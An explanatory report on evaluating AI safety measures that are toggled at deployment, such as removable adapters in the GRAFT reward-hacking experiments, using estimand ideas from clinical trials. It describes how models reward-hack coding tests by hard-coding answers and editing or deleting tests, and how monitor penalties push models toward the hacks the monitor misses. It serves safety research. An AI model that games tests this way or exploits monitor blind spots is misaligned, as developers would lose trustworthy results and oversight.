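# Which comparisons show that an AI safety measure switched on only at deployment works

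## What is a safety measure switched on only at deployment, and what can it be compared with?

Large language models are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce more of it. Most methods of making them behave safely change the model permanently. Further training alters its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, and users get the altered model. A smaller group of methods leaves one step until deployment, when the model goes into service. The developer removes a component that was there during training, adds a new one, or drops an instruction from the prompt, and can undo the step at any time. In this report, "the toggle" means that reversible step. Many of these methods also alter the training itself to prepare the model for the toggle, and "the training change" means that alteration.

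A developer can test a reversible safety measure by running the model with it off and then on, and counting the harmful outputs each time. But the training change may have made the model unusually harmful when the measure is off, in which case a large drop in harmful outputs is little evidence that anyone is safer. The developer could instead compare the deployed model with one trained in the ordinary way, or with the model as it was before any of this training began. The three comparisons give different results, often very different ones.

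### Training, adapters and steering

Fine-tuning means further training a model that already has general abilities, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the data contain the answers, and the model learns to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

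Those scores are stand-ins for what the developer wants. For example, user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passed tests stand in for working code (Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). Reward hacking is earning the reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. A model asked to write a sorting function might write one that, without sorting anything, always returns the one list the visible test checks for.

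An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that a developer trains while the original ones stay frozen. The most common type is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* has only *r* columns and *A* has only *r* rows. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* together hold 32,768 at *r* = 4. Subtracting *BA* restores the original *W* exactly, which makes adapters easy to switch on and off.

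A steering vector changes a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes a text, without changing its weights. The developer adds a fixed direction *v*, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations at some layer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one way to find a direction for a character trait, which is to subtract the average activations for text that does not show the trait from the average for text that does. A negative α pushes the model away from the trait.

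Ablation, finally, means disabling a chosen part of a network, for example by multiplying its output by zero.

### Three kinds of method

Some methods tie unwanted behaviour during training to a component or prompt that the developer removes before deployment. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) trains one adapter purely on an undesired trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), then freezes it and attaches it while a separate task adapter learns from data that show both the trait and something useful. Because the combined model already displays the trait, there is less pressure on the task adapter to learn it. At deployment, the inoculation adapter is discarded and the task adapter is kept. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) uses an instruction to misbehave instead of an adapter, and tests this on four tasks. GRAFT,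 the method in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), uses an adapter that picks up the misbehaviour during the task training itself.

Other methods control who has access to a skill. Knowledge of virology helps people make vaccines and could help someone make a weapon, so a developer may want to offer it only to some users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that builds a network with a small extra module for each sensitive field. GRAM trains the network by gradient routing, which restricts which parameters learn from which examples. Virology papers always update the virology module, but they update the rest of the network only some of the time. The developer can then ablate that module when serving an untrusted user, which removes much of the specialised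 skill.

The remaining methods add a safety component to a finished model. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) train adapters and steering vectors on invented advice sessions and stories that exemplify the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, and subtract the effect of a matching set of texts with no ethical content. They attach the result to small open models, at a strength they can adjust while the model is running, and report results in percentage points relative to the same model without the defence. In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) add a side network to models whose safety had suffered in fine-tuning. The network reads the model's activations and scores each prompt. Prompts that score as harmful get a refusal, and all others go to the fine-tuned model, whose answers are left unchanged.

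This classification depends on when a component is used, since the same object can be used in more than one way. For example, a developer who subtracts a steering vector for malice from a finished model is adding a safety component. Another developer might add the vector during fine-tuning, so that the model doesn't need to shift toward malice to fit the data, and then remove it at deployment, as Riché and colleagues do with an adapter. These two uses need different evidence, because only in the second does the vector affect training.

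A toggle is on when the developer has applied it, as in the version that users get, even if applying it meant removing something. An inoculation adapter is therefore attached in the off state and removed in the on state, while a constitutional adapter is the other way round. In the papers' notation, 1 does not always mean on. Roland and colleagues give each module a switch that is 1 when the module is running, so the restricted model, which has the toggle on, has a 0 there. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a mixing weight of 1 gives the base model's output alone, which is the off state. It helps to check which configuration users get before reading any result.

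### Five rates and three contrasts

Medical researchers can study two interventions at once in a factorial trial, which gives some patients drug A, some drug B, some both and some neither. *Estimands for factorial trials* (Kahan, Morris and colleagues, 2022) shows that "the effect of A" has no definite meaning in such a trial until someone specifies whether the patients also take B, because each patient's outcome may depend on both drugs. In the paper's made-up example, a bad event happens to 50% of patients on neither drug, 33.3% on A alone, 9.1% on B alone and 4.8% on both. Drug A therefore prevents the event in about 17 patients in a hundred when nobody takes B, and in about 4 when everybody does. Both figures are correct, and reporting guidance for these trials now calls for authors to state which one they mean. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*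 (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) explains that guidance item by item.

A training change and a toggle are two interventions in this sense. Let Y(*t*,*d*) be the rate of harmful behaviour, where *t* is 1 if training included the training change and 0 if it did not, and *d* is 1 if the toggle is on and 0 if it is off. For a hazardous skill, "harmful behaviour" means success at the hazardous task. Let Y(start) be the rate for the starting model, which is the model before the training under study began.

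| | Toggle off (*d* = 0) | Toggle on (*d* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Training without the training change (*t* = 0) | Y(0,0): ordinary-training model | Y(0,1): unprepared-toggle control |
| Training with the training change (*t* = 1) | Y(1,0): trained model, toggle off | Y(1,1): deployed model |
| Before the training under study | Y(start): starting model | |

The ordinary-training model is trained on the same task with the same training budget as the deployed model, but without the training change or the toggle. Each of the three contrasts is another model's rate minus the deployed model's rate, so a positive number means the deployed model does less harm.

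| Contrast | Formula | What separates the two models |
|---|---|---|
| On/off | Y(1,0) − Y(1,1) | The toggle |
| With/without | Y(0,0) − Y(1,1) | The training change and the toggle together |
| Baseline | Y(start) − Y(1,1) | All the training under study, and the toggle |

The experiments of Riché and colleagues fit this scheme well. Their model before task fine-tuning gives Y(start), a model fine-tuned on the mixed data with no countermeasure gives Y(0,0), and the task adapter on its own gives Y(1,1). Leaving the inoculation adapter attached would give Y(1,0), which should be high because they trained that adapter to produce the undesired trait. The design would therefore nearly guarantee a large on/off contrast, whether or not the task adapter was clean. They also train a model on a version of the data without the undesired trait, which is a useful yardstick but has no cell in the table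 because its training data differ.

The on/off contrast is still attractive because it requires less training. One training run gives both of its rates, and the only extra work is a second round of testing. The with/without contrast requires another model, trained from the same starting point with the same training budget. In practice it requires several, because training involves random choices and two runs of the same recipe produce different models. Each repetition is called a seed, and Y(*t*,*d*) is best understood as an average over seeds.

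The unprepared-toggle control, Y(0,1), is the same toggle applied to a model whose training did not prepare it. It splits the with/without contrast in two:

Y(0,0) − Y(1,1) = [Y(0,0) − Y(0,1)] + [Y(0,1) − Y(1,1)]

The first bracket is the effect of the toggle alone, and the second is the additional effect of the preparation. If the second is near zero, the developer could have skipped the training change and kept the benefit.

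Researchers do run this control, but they seldom call it that. Wichers and colleagues label their results by training prompt and evaluation prompt, which correspond to the two dimensions of the table above. One of their baselines trains on unmodified prompts and inserts a safety instruction only at test time. If adding that instruction is the toggle, this baseline is Y(0,1). When the toggle is a removal, researchers must first decide what to remove from the control, because an ordinarily trained model has no spare adapter. Ward and colleagues solved this by giving a model the same two adapters as in GRAFT, training both on all the data, and then ablating one.

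### An invented example

Suppose a developer trains a coding model by reinforcement learning and measures how often it hacks its tests. The starting model hacks them on 10% of tasks, and ordinary training raises the rate to 24%. The developer also trains a second copy with a removable adapter that absorbs the hacking. That copy hacks on 64% of tasks with the adapter attached and 4% with it removed. As a control, the developer adds a similar adapter to an ordinary training run and lets the adapter learn from everything. Once that adapter is removed, the model hacks on 20% of tasks.

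The on/off contrast is 64 − 4 = 60 percentage points, the with/without contrast is 24 − 4 = 20, and the baseline contrast is 10 − 4 = 6. All three figures are correct, even though the largest is ten times the smallest.

The deployed model's 4% enters all three contrasts, so they differ only because it is compared with a different model in each. The on/off contrast exceeds the with/without contrast by Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), here 40 points, which is hacking that the training change added in a configuration no user will meet. The with/without contrast exceeds the baseline contrast by Y(0,0) − Y(start), here 14 points, which is the hacking that ordinary training would have taught. The method deserves credit for preventing those 14 points, but the baseline contrast leaves them out. In the control, removing an unprepared adapter lowers the rate from 24% to 20%, so 4 of the 20 points in the with/without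 contrast needed no preparation and 16 did.

Much of this is hard to see in relative figures without the underlying rates. The deployed model hacks 94% less than it does with the measure off, 83% less than the ordinary-training model and 60% less than the starting model, which makes the results look similar. Kahan and colleagues' drug example shows the same problem more strongly. Drug A halves the odds of the event whether or not patients also take drug B, but the number of patients it spares differs fourfold between the two cases.

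If the adapter absorbed less of the hacking, so that the deployed model hacked on 30% of tasks instead of 4%, every contrast would drop by 26 points. The on/off contrast would still be 34, and the developer could truthfully say that removing the adapter cuts hacking by more than half. But the with/without contrast would be −6 and the baseline contrast −20, so users would get less hacking from the ordinary-training model, and less still from the model the developer started from.

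## How far apart can the three comparisons be in one experiment?

The GRAFT experiments give measured values for nearly every rate in the invented example, but the contrasts rank differently. The on/off contrast was the largest in the example, whereas in one of the GRAFT tests the with/without contrast is the largest at 53 percentage points, followed by the on/off contrast at 30 and the baseline contrast at less than 2. Much of the difference between these contrasts may come from how Ward and colleagues trained the models they compare, so the numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how each model was trained.

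### Training with a monitor that misses some hacks

A monitor here is a program or another model that reads a model's attempts during reinforcement learning and flags those that look like reward hacking. One use is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each flagged attempt. But real monitors miss some hacks, and once the others are penalized, the missed ones become the model's highest-reward option. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that a monitor that is useful early in training may therefore fail to detect hacking later on.

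GRAFT leaves the reward alone and uses the monitor to decide which parameters learn from each attempt. It freezes the original model and attaches two adapters, named RETAIN and FORGET. Training then repeats these steps:

1. With both adapters attached, the model makes several attempts at each problem (16 in the main experiment). The reward function scores them, and the monitor has no influence on the scores.
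2. The monitor flags the attempts that it recognises as hacks.
3. The training algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage, which is its score minus an average score for the same problem, divided by a measure of spread. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
4. Unflagged attempts update both adapters. Flagged attempts update only FORGET, with twice the usual strength.
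5. With FORGET detached, the model also attempts problems from an anchor environment, a separate set of tasks that ideally offers no way to hack. These attempts update only RETAIN.

After training, the developer removes FORGET and deploys the model with RETAIN alone. This removal is the toggle, so the measure is "off" when both adapters are attached.

Step 4 doubles the training strength for flagged attempts because they update only half of the trainable parameters. Without the doubling, training would reinforce detected hacks less than everything else, so the monitor would in effect act as a penalty.

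In step 3, Ward and colleagues take the average from the unflagged attempts alone. Suppose that 8 of 16 attempts are flagged hacks that all score 1, and that 2 of the 8 unflagged attempts score 1 while the other 6 score 0. The average is 0.625 over all 16 attempts but only 0.25 over the unflagged ones. Subtracting 0.625 from every score would give the attempts that reach RETAIN a negative advantage on average, which Ward and colleagues found made the deployed configuration unstable. Subtracting 0.25 gives an honest success an advantage of 0.75 before the division, instead of 0.375.

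The anchor environment trains the model in the configuration that users will get. Without it, the model would always train with both adapters attached, and RETAIN might come to depend on FORGET. In the main experiment, 64 of every 1,088 attempts (about 6%) come from the anchor environment.

The form of the adapters also matters. Each adapter adds a narrow branch beside the feed-forward block in every layer, and the pair adds about 0.7% to the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model. LoRA adapters separated the behaviours less well. Two LoRAs on the same weight matrix add up to *W* + *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂. If each product could be any matrix, every unflagged attempt would push both products in exactly the same direction, and the adapters would tend to learn the same things.

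Step 4 has a weakness, since hacks that the monitor misses update RETAIN. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why RETAIN may still learn little from them. First, a model that already earns its reward through detected hacks gains little by finding new ones, so undetected hacks may rarely appear in training. Second, if they do appear, FORGET may already have made them likely, leaving little to reinforce, as with inoculation. Third, FORGET may absorb most of each update because it already contains features useful for hacking. In the main experiment the undetected kinds of hack did not emerge, which fits the first reason. The evidence for the other two is much weaker.

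### The Countdown-Code experiment

Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle. Given the numbers 44, 19 and 35 and the target 98, a correct answer is 44 + 19 + 35. In the coding version, Countdown-Code, the model receives one file for its answer and another containing the test, and it must return both. It earns the reward if the test passes and the format is right. It can therefore earn the reward by solving the puzzle, but also by making the test accept everything, changing the numbers, or deleting the rule that each number must appear exactly once. The monitor detects only tests that pass trivially.

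Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on these puzzles. They used clean LeetCode programming problems as the anchor environment and ran GRAFT with eight seeds. They ran each of the alternatives with three:

- No intervention is ordinary reinforcement learning on Countdown-Code, which makes it the ordinary-training model.
- The reward penalty subtracts points for flagged attempts.
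- Inoculation prompting here uses an instruction to hack.
- Preventative steering uses a steering vector for hacking in the same way, during training only.
- The anchor-only model trains on LeetCode and never sees Countdown.
- GRAFT without routing is the unprepared-toggle control, which trains both adapters on all the attempts before ablating one.

The starting model hacked on 4.7% of the puzzles. After GRAFT training, it hacked on up to 38% with both adapters attached and on 1.6% with FORGET removed. The on/off contrast is as much as 36 points, while the baseline contrast is about 3. The hack rate was about 26% with the reward penalty and about 22% with GRAFT without routing.

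The low hack rate does not come from a failure to learn, because the share of puzzles the model solved rose from 60.2% to 79.2% on a version that rules out hacking (the main text gives a smaller gain, of about 16 points). Three further runs of GRAFT without the anchor steps did about as well, with 77.8% solved and a hack rate of 0.4%. On Countdown-Code, then, routing changed the hack rate by about 20 points, and the anchor made no clear difference.

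A developer who relied on the training monitor would have seen very little of this. Ward and colleagues ranked the trained models by what a developer can observe, which is the reward minus twice the rate of detectable hacks. Excluding GRAFT, the top-ranked model came from a reward-penalty run and actually hacked on 28% of the puzzles. Any of the three comparisons would also miss hacks if the researchers counted them with the training monitor, so they need a separate and more complete way of counting.

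The results also depend on the puzzles, all of which originally had a loophole. When Ward and colleagues closed the loophole in half of them and stated in those prompts that the test was read-only, all the methods reached about the same solve rate, and inoculation prompting led to as little hacking as GRAFT.

### The contrasts on two new tasks

The fullest figures come from two transfer tests, which check whether habits learned on Countdown carry over to other tasks. Ward and colleagues took programming problems from two collections, HumanEval and LeetCode, and put them into the same two-file format, with a test that the model can edit. They report total hack rates for the starting model and for GRAFT with and without FORGET. For the other models, they give separate rates for five categories: hard-coded answers, trivially passing tests, replaced tests, deleted tests and other edits. The remaining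 totals below are sums of those categories, so rounding may put them off by about a tenth of a point.

| Model | HumanEval: hacks (%) | HumanEval: solved (%) | LeetCode: hacks (%) | LeetCode: hidden tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention, Y(0,0) | 29.2 | 44.6 | 62.9 | 19.5 |
| GRAFT, toggle off, Y(1,0) | 8.7 | 67.0 | 39.6 | 27.2 |
| GRAFT, toggle on, Y(1,1) | 1.2 | 68.9 | 9.9 | 31.3 |
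| Starting model, Y(start) | 1.4 | 60.5 | 11.5 | 28.7 |
| GRAFT without routing, Y(0,1) | 3.0 | 72.5 | 24.5 | 29.0 |
| Reward penalty | 7.4 | 70.7 | 39.3 | 25.5 |
| Inoculation prompting | 6.0 | 61.1 | 24.8 | 26.3 |
| Preventative steering | 18.0 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 19.0 |
| Anchor-only | 0.7 | 75.1 | 8.8 | 46.4 |

The contrasts, in percentage points, are:

| Contrast | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
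| With/without | 29.2 − 1.2 = 28.0 | 62.9 − 9.9 = 53.0 |
| On/off | 8.7 − 1.2 = 7.5 | 39.6 − 9.9 = 29.7 |
| Baseline | 1.4 − 1.2 = 0.2 | 11.5 − 9.9 = 1.6 |

The baseline contrasts are close to zero. HumanEval has 164 problems, and the models made eight attempts at each, so 0.2 points is two or three hacks in about 1,300 attempts. On these tasks, the model hacked about as often after training with GRAFT as it had at the start. That is still an achievement, since ordinary training on Countdown made it hack five times as often on LeetCode and about twenty times as often on HumanEval. But nobody could infer from a 30-point drop at the toggle that the deployed model hacks only slightly less than the model Ward and colleagues started with.

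As in the invented example, the on/off and with/without contrasts differ by Y(1,0) − Y(0,0). Adding and subtracting the ordinary-training rate shows why:

Y(1,0) − Y(1,1) = [Y(0,0) − Y(1,1)] + [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)]

The first bracket on the right is the with/without contrast, which is 53.0 on LeetCode and 28.0 on HumanEval. The second bracket is 39.6 − 62.9 = −23.3 on LeetCode and 8.7 − 29.2 = −20.5 on HumanEval. Adding the two brackets gives the on/off contrast, which is 29.7 on LeetCode and 7.5 on HumanEval. Because the second bracket is negative on both tests, the on/off contrast understates how much better the deployed model is than the ordinary-training model. On HumanEval it is only about a quarter of the difference.

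The same identity holds for each category of hack, so it can show which categories cause the disagreement. On LeetCode, hard-coding the answers that the visible test expects accounts for 31.2 points of the ordinary-training model's hack rate and 30.8 points of GRAFT's with the toggle off, so the two contrasts nearly agree for this category, at 23.6 and 23.2 points. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from trivially passing tests, which the ordinary-training model writes in 19.2% of its attempts and GRAFT with the toggle off writes in 3.2%.

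The model could not have learned hard-coding from Countdown-Code, because each prompt there is a single puzzle with no held-back tests. The FORGET adapter must therefore have picked up something broader than the one trick it was trained on, and removing the adapter removed that broader tendency too. Ward and colleagues also tried five prompt formats that looked less like the training format, and attaching FORGET raised the hack rate substantially in only one of them. In that format, which showed the LeetCode tests but did not allow edits, the model hacked on 40.6% of attempts with both adapters attached, against 12.3% for the starting model. In the other four, the hack rate with FORGET attached stayed within about two points of the starting model's, and removing FORGET lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points. An on/off comparison in one of those four formats would have found worse performance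 and almost no reduction in hacking. Performance may have fallen because unflagged attempts update both adapters, so some useful skill ends up in FORGET and is removed with it.

Another problem with relying on the on/off contrast is that it varies widely between runs. Across the eight GRAFT seeds, the LeetCode hack rate has a standard deviation of 15.1 points with the toggle off and 1.0 with it on. A run whose hack rate with the toggle off is one standard deviation above average would have an on/off contrast of about 45 points, and a run one standard deviation below would have about 15, but users would get nearly the same hack rate from both. A large contrast in one run may just mean that FORGET learned to hack unusually well.

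The with/without contrast is also uncertain, because the ordinary-training figures rest on three runs each. The standard error of the total is at most the sum of the five categories' standard errors, which is 8.4 points on LeetCode and 10.5 on HumanEval. The 53-point contrast on LeetCode is far larger than that, but the 28-point contrast on HumanEval could easily be 20 or 35.

### When the on/off contrast overstates the benefit

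The on/off contrast overstates the gain over ordinary training when Y(1,0) is higher than Y(0,0), as in the invented example. This is likely when the training change itself creates the harmful behaviour, as when Riché and colleagues train an adapter only on an undesired trait, or when ordinary training teaches little of the behaviour. Suppose a developer closes most of the loopholes in a set of coding tasks, so that a model trained in the ordinary way hacks on 5% of them. A model with a removable adapter that learns only from flagged hacks might still hack on 40%. If the deployed model, with the adapter removed, hacks on 4%, the on/off contrast is 36 points but the gain over ordinary training is 1 point.

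The identity also holds if another model replaces the ordinary-training model. Few developers who have a monitor would choose between GRAFT and doing nothing, so the other rows of the table are relevant. Inoculation prompting hacks on 24.8% of LeetCode attempts. GRAFT's advantage over it is 24.8 − 9.9 = 14.9 points, and the on/off contrast of 29.7 points is about twice that. The reward penalty's rate of 39.3% is almost the same as GRAFT's 39.6% with the toggle off, so the on/off contrast happens to be close to GRAFT's 29.4-point advantage over the penalty. On HumanEval, GRAFT's advantage over the penalty is 6.2 points and the on/off contrast is 7.5. The same on/off contrast can therefore understate, overstate or roughly match GRAFT's advantage, depending on what the developer would have done instead.

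The reward-penalty model also illustrates the blind spot. It writes trivially passing tests in only 0.4% of LeetCode attempts, down from 19.2% with no intervention. But it hard-codes answers in 28.8% of attempts, and it replaces the tests in 9.6%, compared with 7.1% for the unpenalised model.

### How much of the benefit comes from routing?

The control without routing splits the with/without contrast into a part due to ablation and a part due to routing. On LeetCode, the hack rate falls from 62.9% for the ordinary-training model to 24.5% for this control, a drop of 38.4 points. Routing accounts for the remaining 14.6 points of the contrast. By this calculation, 72% of the contrast occurs without routing. On HumanEval, the share is 94% (26.2 of 28.0 points).

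These shares, which make routing look minor, depend on which step comes first in the calculation. Going from the ordinary-training model to GRAFT with the toggle off adds the routing before the ablation and gives quite a different result.

| Test and order of steps | Points assigned to ablation | Points assigned to routing |
|---|---|---|
| LeetCode, ablation first | 38.4 | 14.6 |
| LeetCode, routing first | 29.7 | 23.3 |
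| HumanEval, ablation first | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| HumanEval, routing first | 7.5 | 20.5 |

Routing accounts for 6% of the benefit on HumanEval if it is added after ablation and 73% if it is added first. The order matters because either step alone removes most of the hacking, leaving little for the other to remove. Starting from the ordinary-training model, ablation alone gives a benefit of 26.2 points and routing alone 20.5, but the two together give only 28.0.

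A standard way to avoid choosing an order is to use the Shapley value from game theory, which gives each contributor its average contribution over all possible orders. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026), a separate method from GRAFT despite the similar name, applies it to language models that search the web. It divides an agent's work into four roles, such as writing the search query and extracting the final answer, and assigns each role to the model from either before or after reinforcement learning. The results from all 16 combinations show how much each role contributes to the improvement. Writing the query, for instance, never accounts for more than 15% of the improvement. For GRAFT, averaging over the two orders gives a contribution of about 34 points for ablation and 19 for routing on LeetCode, and about 17 and 11 on HumanEval.

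An average is a fair way to share credit, but it doesn't tell a developer what would happen if they left one ingredient out. For routing, that effect is the control's rate minus the deployed model's, which is 14.6 points on LeetCode, 1.8 on HumanEval and about 20 on Countdown-Code. For ablation, it is the full on/off contrast, which a developer would lose by training with routing and then leaving FORGET attached.

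A more basic difficulty is that the combinations in the GRAFT experiment are less clean than Selvendran's. Selvendran could swap models within a single run without retraining, whereas Ward and colleagues had to train separate models, which differ in more than routing and ablation. They tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, separately for most methods. GRAFT and its variants without routing or anchoring used 1.67 × 10⁻⁴, while the run with no intervention used 5 × 10⁻⁴, three times as much. Over the same 200 steps, a model may learn to hack more thoroughly simply because its learning rate is higher.

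The anchor steps are a second possible difference. The appendix does not state whether the control without routing kept them. The control's name suggests that only the routing is missing, particularly since a different variant is called GRAFT without anchoring. The control solves 72.5% of the HumanEval problems, close to GRAFT's 68.9% and far above the 44.6% of the run with no intervention. That fits this reading, but a lower learning rate could have the same effect. If the control did keep the anchor steps, it had some honest practice on LeetCode, which the ordinary-training model never had.

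The 38.4 points in the ablation-first row therefore combine the effects of ablation, a lower learning rate, the extra adapter structure and perhaps the anchor. Ward and colleagues do not report how often the control hacked before they ablated one of its adapters, which would resolve much of the uncertainty. If it hacked on 60% of LeetCode attempts with both adapters attached, then removing an arbitrary adapter would eliminate most of the hacking. If it hacked on 30%, ablation would account for only 5 or 6 points and the gentler training for the rest.

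The routing-first rows suggest that the training differences are substantial. Routing should not make the model hack much less while both adapters are attached, because the updates to FORGET are doubled to keep the pressure toward hacking the same. Yet GRAFT with the toggle off hacks 23.3 points less than the ordinary-training model on LeetCode and 20.5 points less on HumanEval. Some of that gap may arise because routing changes which hacks the model discovers, but the lower learning rate and the LeetCode practice are at least as plausible as explanations.

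The comparison between GRAFT and the control without routing has fewer confounds. Both used the same learning rate and had an adapter removed at the end, so they differ only in routing if the control kept the anchor. But the control's LeetCode rate comes from three runs, and its standard error could be as high as 7 points, so the 14.6 points credited to routing are only about twice that.

### The model that trained only on the anchor environment

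The anchor-only model, which used no part of GRAFT, had the best results on both transfer tests. It hacked on 8.8% of LeetCode attempts and 0.7% of HumanEval attempts, slightly less than GRAFT in each case, so GRAFT's contrast against it is −1.1 points on LeetCode and −0.5 on HumanEval. It also passed 46.4% of the hidden LeetCode tests, compared with GRAFT's 31.3%, and solved 75.1% of the HumanEval problems, compared with GRAFT's 68.9%.

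The LeetCode comparison is unfair because the anchor-only model trained only on LeetCode problems, while about 94% of GRAFT's attempts were at Countdown puzzles and the ordinary-training model had no LeetCode training at all. HumanEval was new to all of them, but it is much closer to LeetCode than to an arithmetic puzzle like Countdown. A developer who has a supply of clean programming problems and wants a model that programs better would do well to train on those problems and skip Countdown. GRAFT is meant for a developer who wants the skill that the hackable environment teaches but has no clean version of that environment.

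Even so, the anchor-only model raises a real doubt about the with/without contrast on LeetCode. GRAFT's training included clean practice on LeetCode and the ordinary training did not, so part of the 53 points may come from a small amount of clean practice that any method could have added. Ward and colleagues raise a similar doubt about task performance in one of their small-model experiments. They can largely dismiss the doubt on Countdown-Code, because GRAFT without the anchor steps hacked just as rarely there and solved almost as many puzzles. They do not report how that version of GRAFT behaves on LeetCode or HumanEval.

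## How do clinical trials define the effect they measure?

In drug trials, too, one set of patients and measurements can support estimates of several different effects, and investigators may publish a result without stating which effect they estimated. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of dupilumab, an asthma drug, that measured lung function after 12 weeks. Some patients stopped taking the drug early, and some needed rescue treatment when their asthma flared up. The investigators called their analysis "intention-to-treat", which normally means comparing everyone by assigned group, whatever they went on to take. But they treated measurements taken after stopping or rescue as missing, and their statistical model in effect filled in what those patients would have scored if they had stayed on the drug and never needed rescue. Their result therefore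 described dupilumab's effect under ideal conditions, although "intention-to-treat" suggests its effect as patients actually use it.

*The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) discusses a trial of semaglutide for type 2 diabetes. More patients on placebo than on semaglutide needed extra medication to control their blood sugar. Comparing everyone's blood sugar at the end therefore compares semaglutide with placebo plus a good deal of other medication. A health service may want to know the result of that comparison, but it doesn't isolate the effect of semaglutide.

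In 2010, the US National Research Council criticised how trials handled missing data and argued that a trial's main goal is to estimate a stated causal quantity, the estimand. Regulators then led a working group at the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators. ICH finished the group's addendum, E9(R1), in November 2019. According to *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (2025), the main motive was unclear handling of events such as stopping a drug, since many analyses labelled intention-to-treat had stopped following patients after such events. By 2024, regulators in Europe, the US, Canada, China and several other places required estimands in applications.

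### From the objective to the sensitivity analysis

FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the edition from the US Food and Drug Administration, defines an estimand as a precise description of the treatment effect that a trial sets out to measure. It comes second in a fixed order of planning, which Kahan and colleagues illustrate with a trial in eye surgery:

1. The objective is the general aim, here to find out whether triamcinolone, a steroid, helps people recover their sight after surgery on a badly injured eye.
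2. The estimand makes the aim exact. It was the difference in the proportion of patients who could read at least 10 more letters on a chart after six months, whether or not they switched treatments or took others as well.
3. The estimator is the method of calculation. To match this estimand, the investigators had to follow all patients and analyse everyone with data, including those who had switched.
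4. The estimate is the resulting number, 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −8.6 to 15.6.
5. The sensitivity analysis tests the assumptions behind the estimate. Some patients had no six-month measurement, so the investigators repeated the calculation under other assumptions about them and reached the same conclusion.

A sensitivity analysis must keep the same estimand, because the answer to a different question doesn't show how robust the original answer was. Recounting the harmful outputs with a stricter or more lenient judge would therefore check the robustness of an on/off contrast, but a with/without contrast would not.

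The FDA also warns against letting the available data or a convenient method determine the estimand. This is tempting for developers of toggled safety measures, because comparing results with the measure on and off is so easy.

### The five attributes and the five strategies

In most accounts of E9(R1), an estimand has five attributes. The table lists them for one of Drury and colleagues' questions about the semaglutide trial and for a toggled safety measure.

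| Attribute | Semaglutide trial | Toggled safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 14 mg of semaglutide a day, or placebo | The toggle alone, or training and toggle together, and the alternative |
| Population | Adults with type 2 diabetes | Training runs, or one released model |
| Variable | Change in average blood sugar by week 26 | Whether an output is harmful, on which prompts and by whose count |
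| Handling of intercurrent events | Include the effects of stopping the drug and of rescue medication | A rule for collapsed training runs, later fine-tuning and so on |
| Population-level summary | Difference in means | Difference in average rates, or a ratio |

An intercurrent event is something that happens after treatment starts and changes what the outcome means or whether it exists. Rescue medication changes what a blood-sugar reading reveals about semaglutide, and death leaves no reading to take. A reading that the clinic could have taken but didn't is missing data, which is a problem for the estimator. ICH describes five strategies for intercurrent events, and a trial can use different ones for different events:

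- Treatment policy counts the event as part of the treatment. The semaglutide trial can compare final blood sugar whether or not patients took rescue medication.
- A hypothetical strategy concerns what would have happened without the event, such as patients' blood sugar if rescue medication had not been available.
- A composite strategy builds the event into the outcome. In a trial of mepolizumab for nasal polyps, a patient who needs surgery can receive the worst possible polyp score.
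- While on treatment uses outcomes only up to the event. In a safety trial of arthritis painkillers, 68.8% of patients stopped taking their assigned drug, so researchers might count heart attacks and strokes only until 30 days after each patient stopped.
- Principal stratum restricts the population to people who would, or would not, have the event. In a COVID-19 vaccine trial, this could be the people who would get both injections on time whether assigned vaccine or placebo.

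Kahan and colleagues show how much the choice matters by scoring one imaginary patient in all five ways. The patient scores 3 after one month, then stops treatment and scores 5 after two months, when the trial ends. The score is 5 under treatment policy and 3 under while on treatment. It is 0 under a composite strategy that gives 0 to anyone who stops. Under the hypothetical strategy, it is the score the patient would have had by continuing, say 9, which researchers must estimate because nobody observed it. A principal stratum of people who would not stop excludes this patient.

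### What is the treatment, and who are the patients?

A drug treatment can be a sequence of interventions, and so can a safety method. If the claim is that removing an adapter makes a certain model safer, the treatment is just the removal. A claim that developers should adopt the method requires a broader treatment that also includes the earlier training change. The description of that treatment must include anything else that changes with it, such as the learning rate in the GRAFT experiments.

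The population depends on what receives the treatment. A toggle acts on a finished model, so for a claim about one released model, that model and a well-chosen sample of prompts may be enough. A training change acts on a training run, so the runs correspond to patients in a clinical trial, and prompts are repeated measurements on each run. Testing one model trained with the change and one trained without it on 10,000 prompts measures both models precisely, but the sample is still only two runs.

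A developer can also ask for a with/without comparison for one released model. Nobody can identify the particular model that ordinary training would have produced instead, so the developer has to compare the released model with an average over ordinary training runs.

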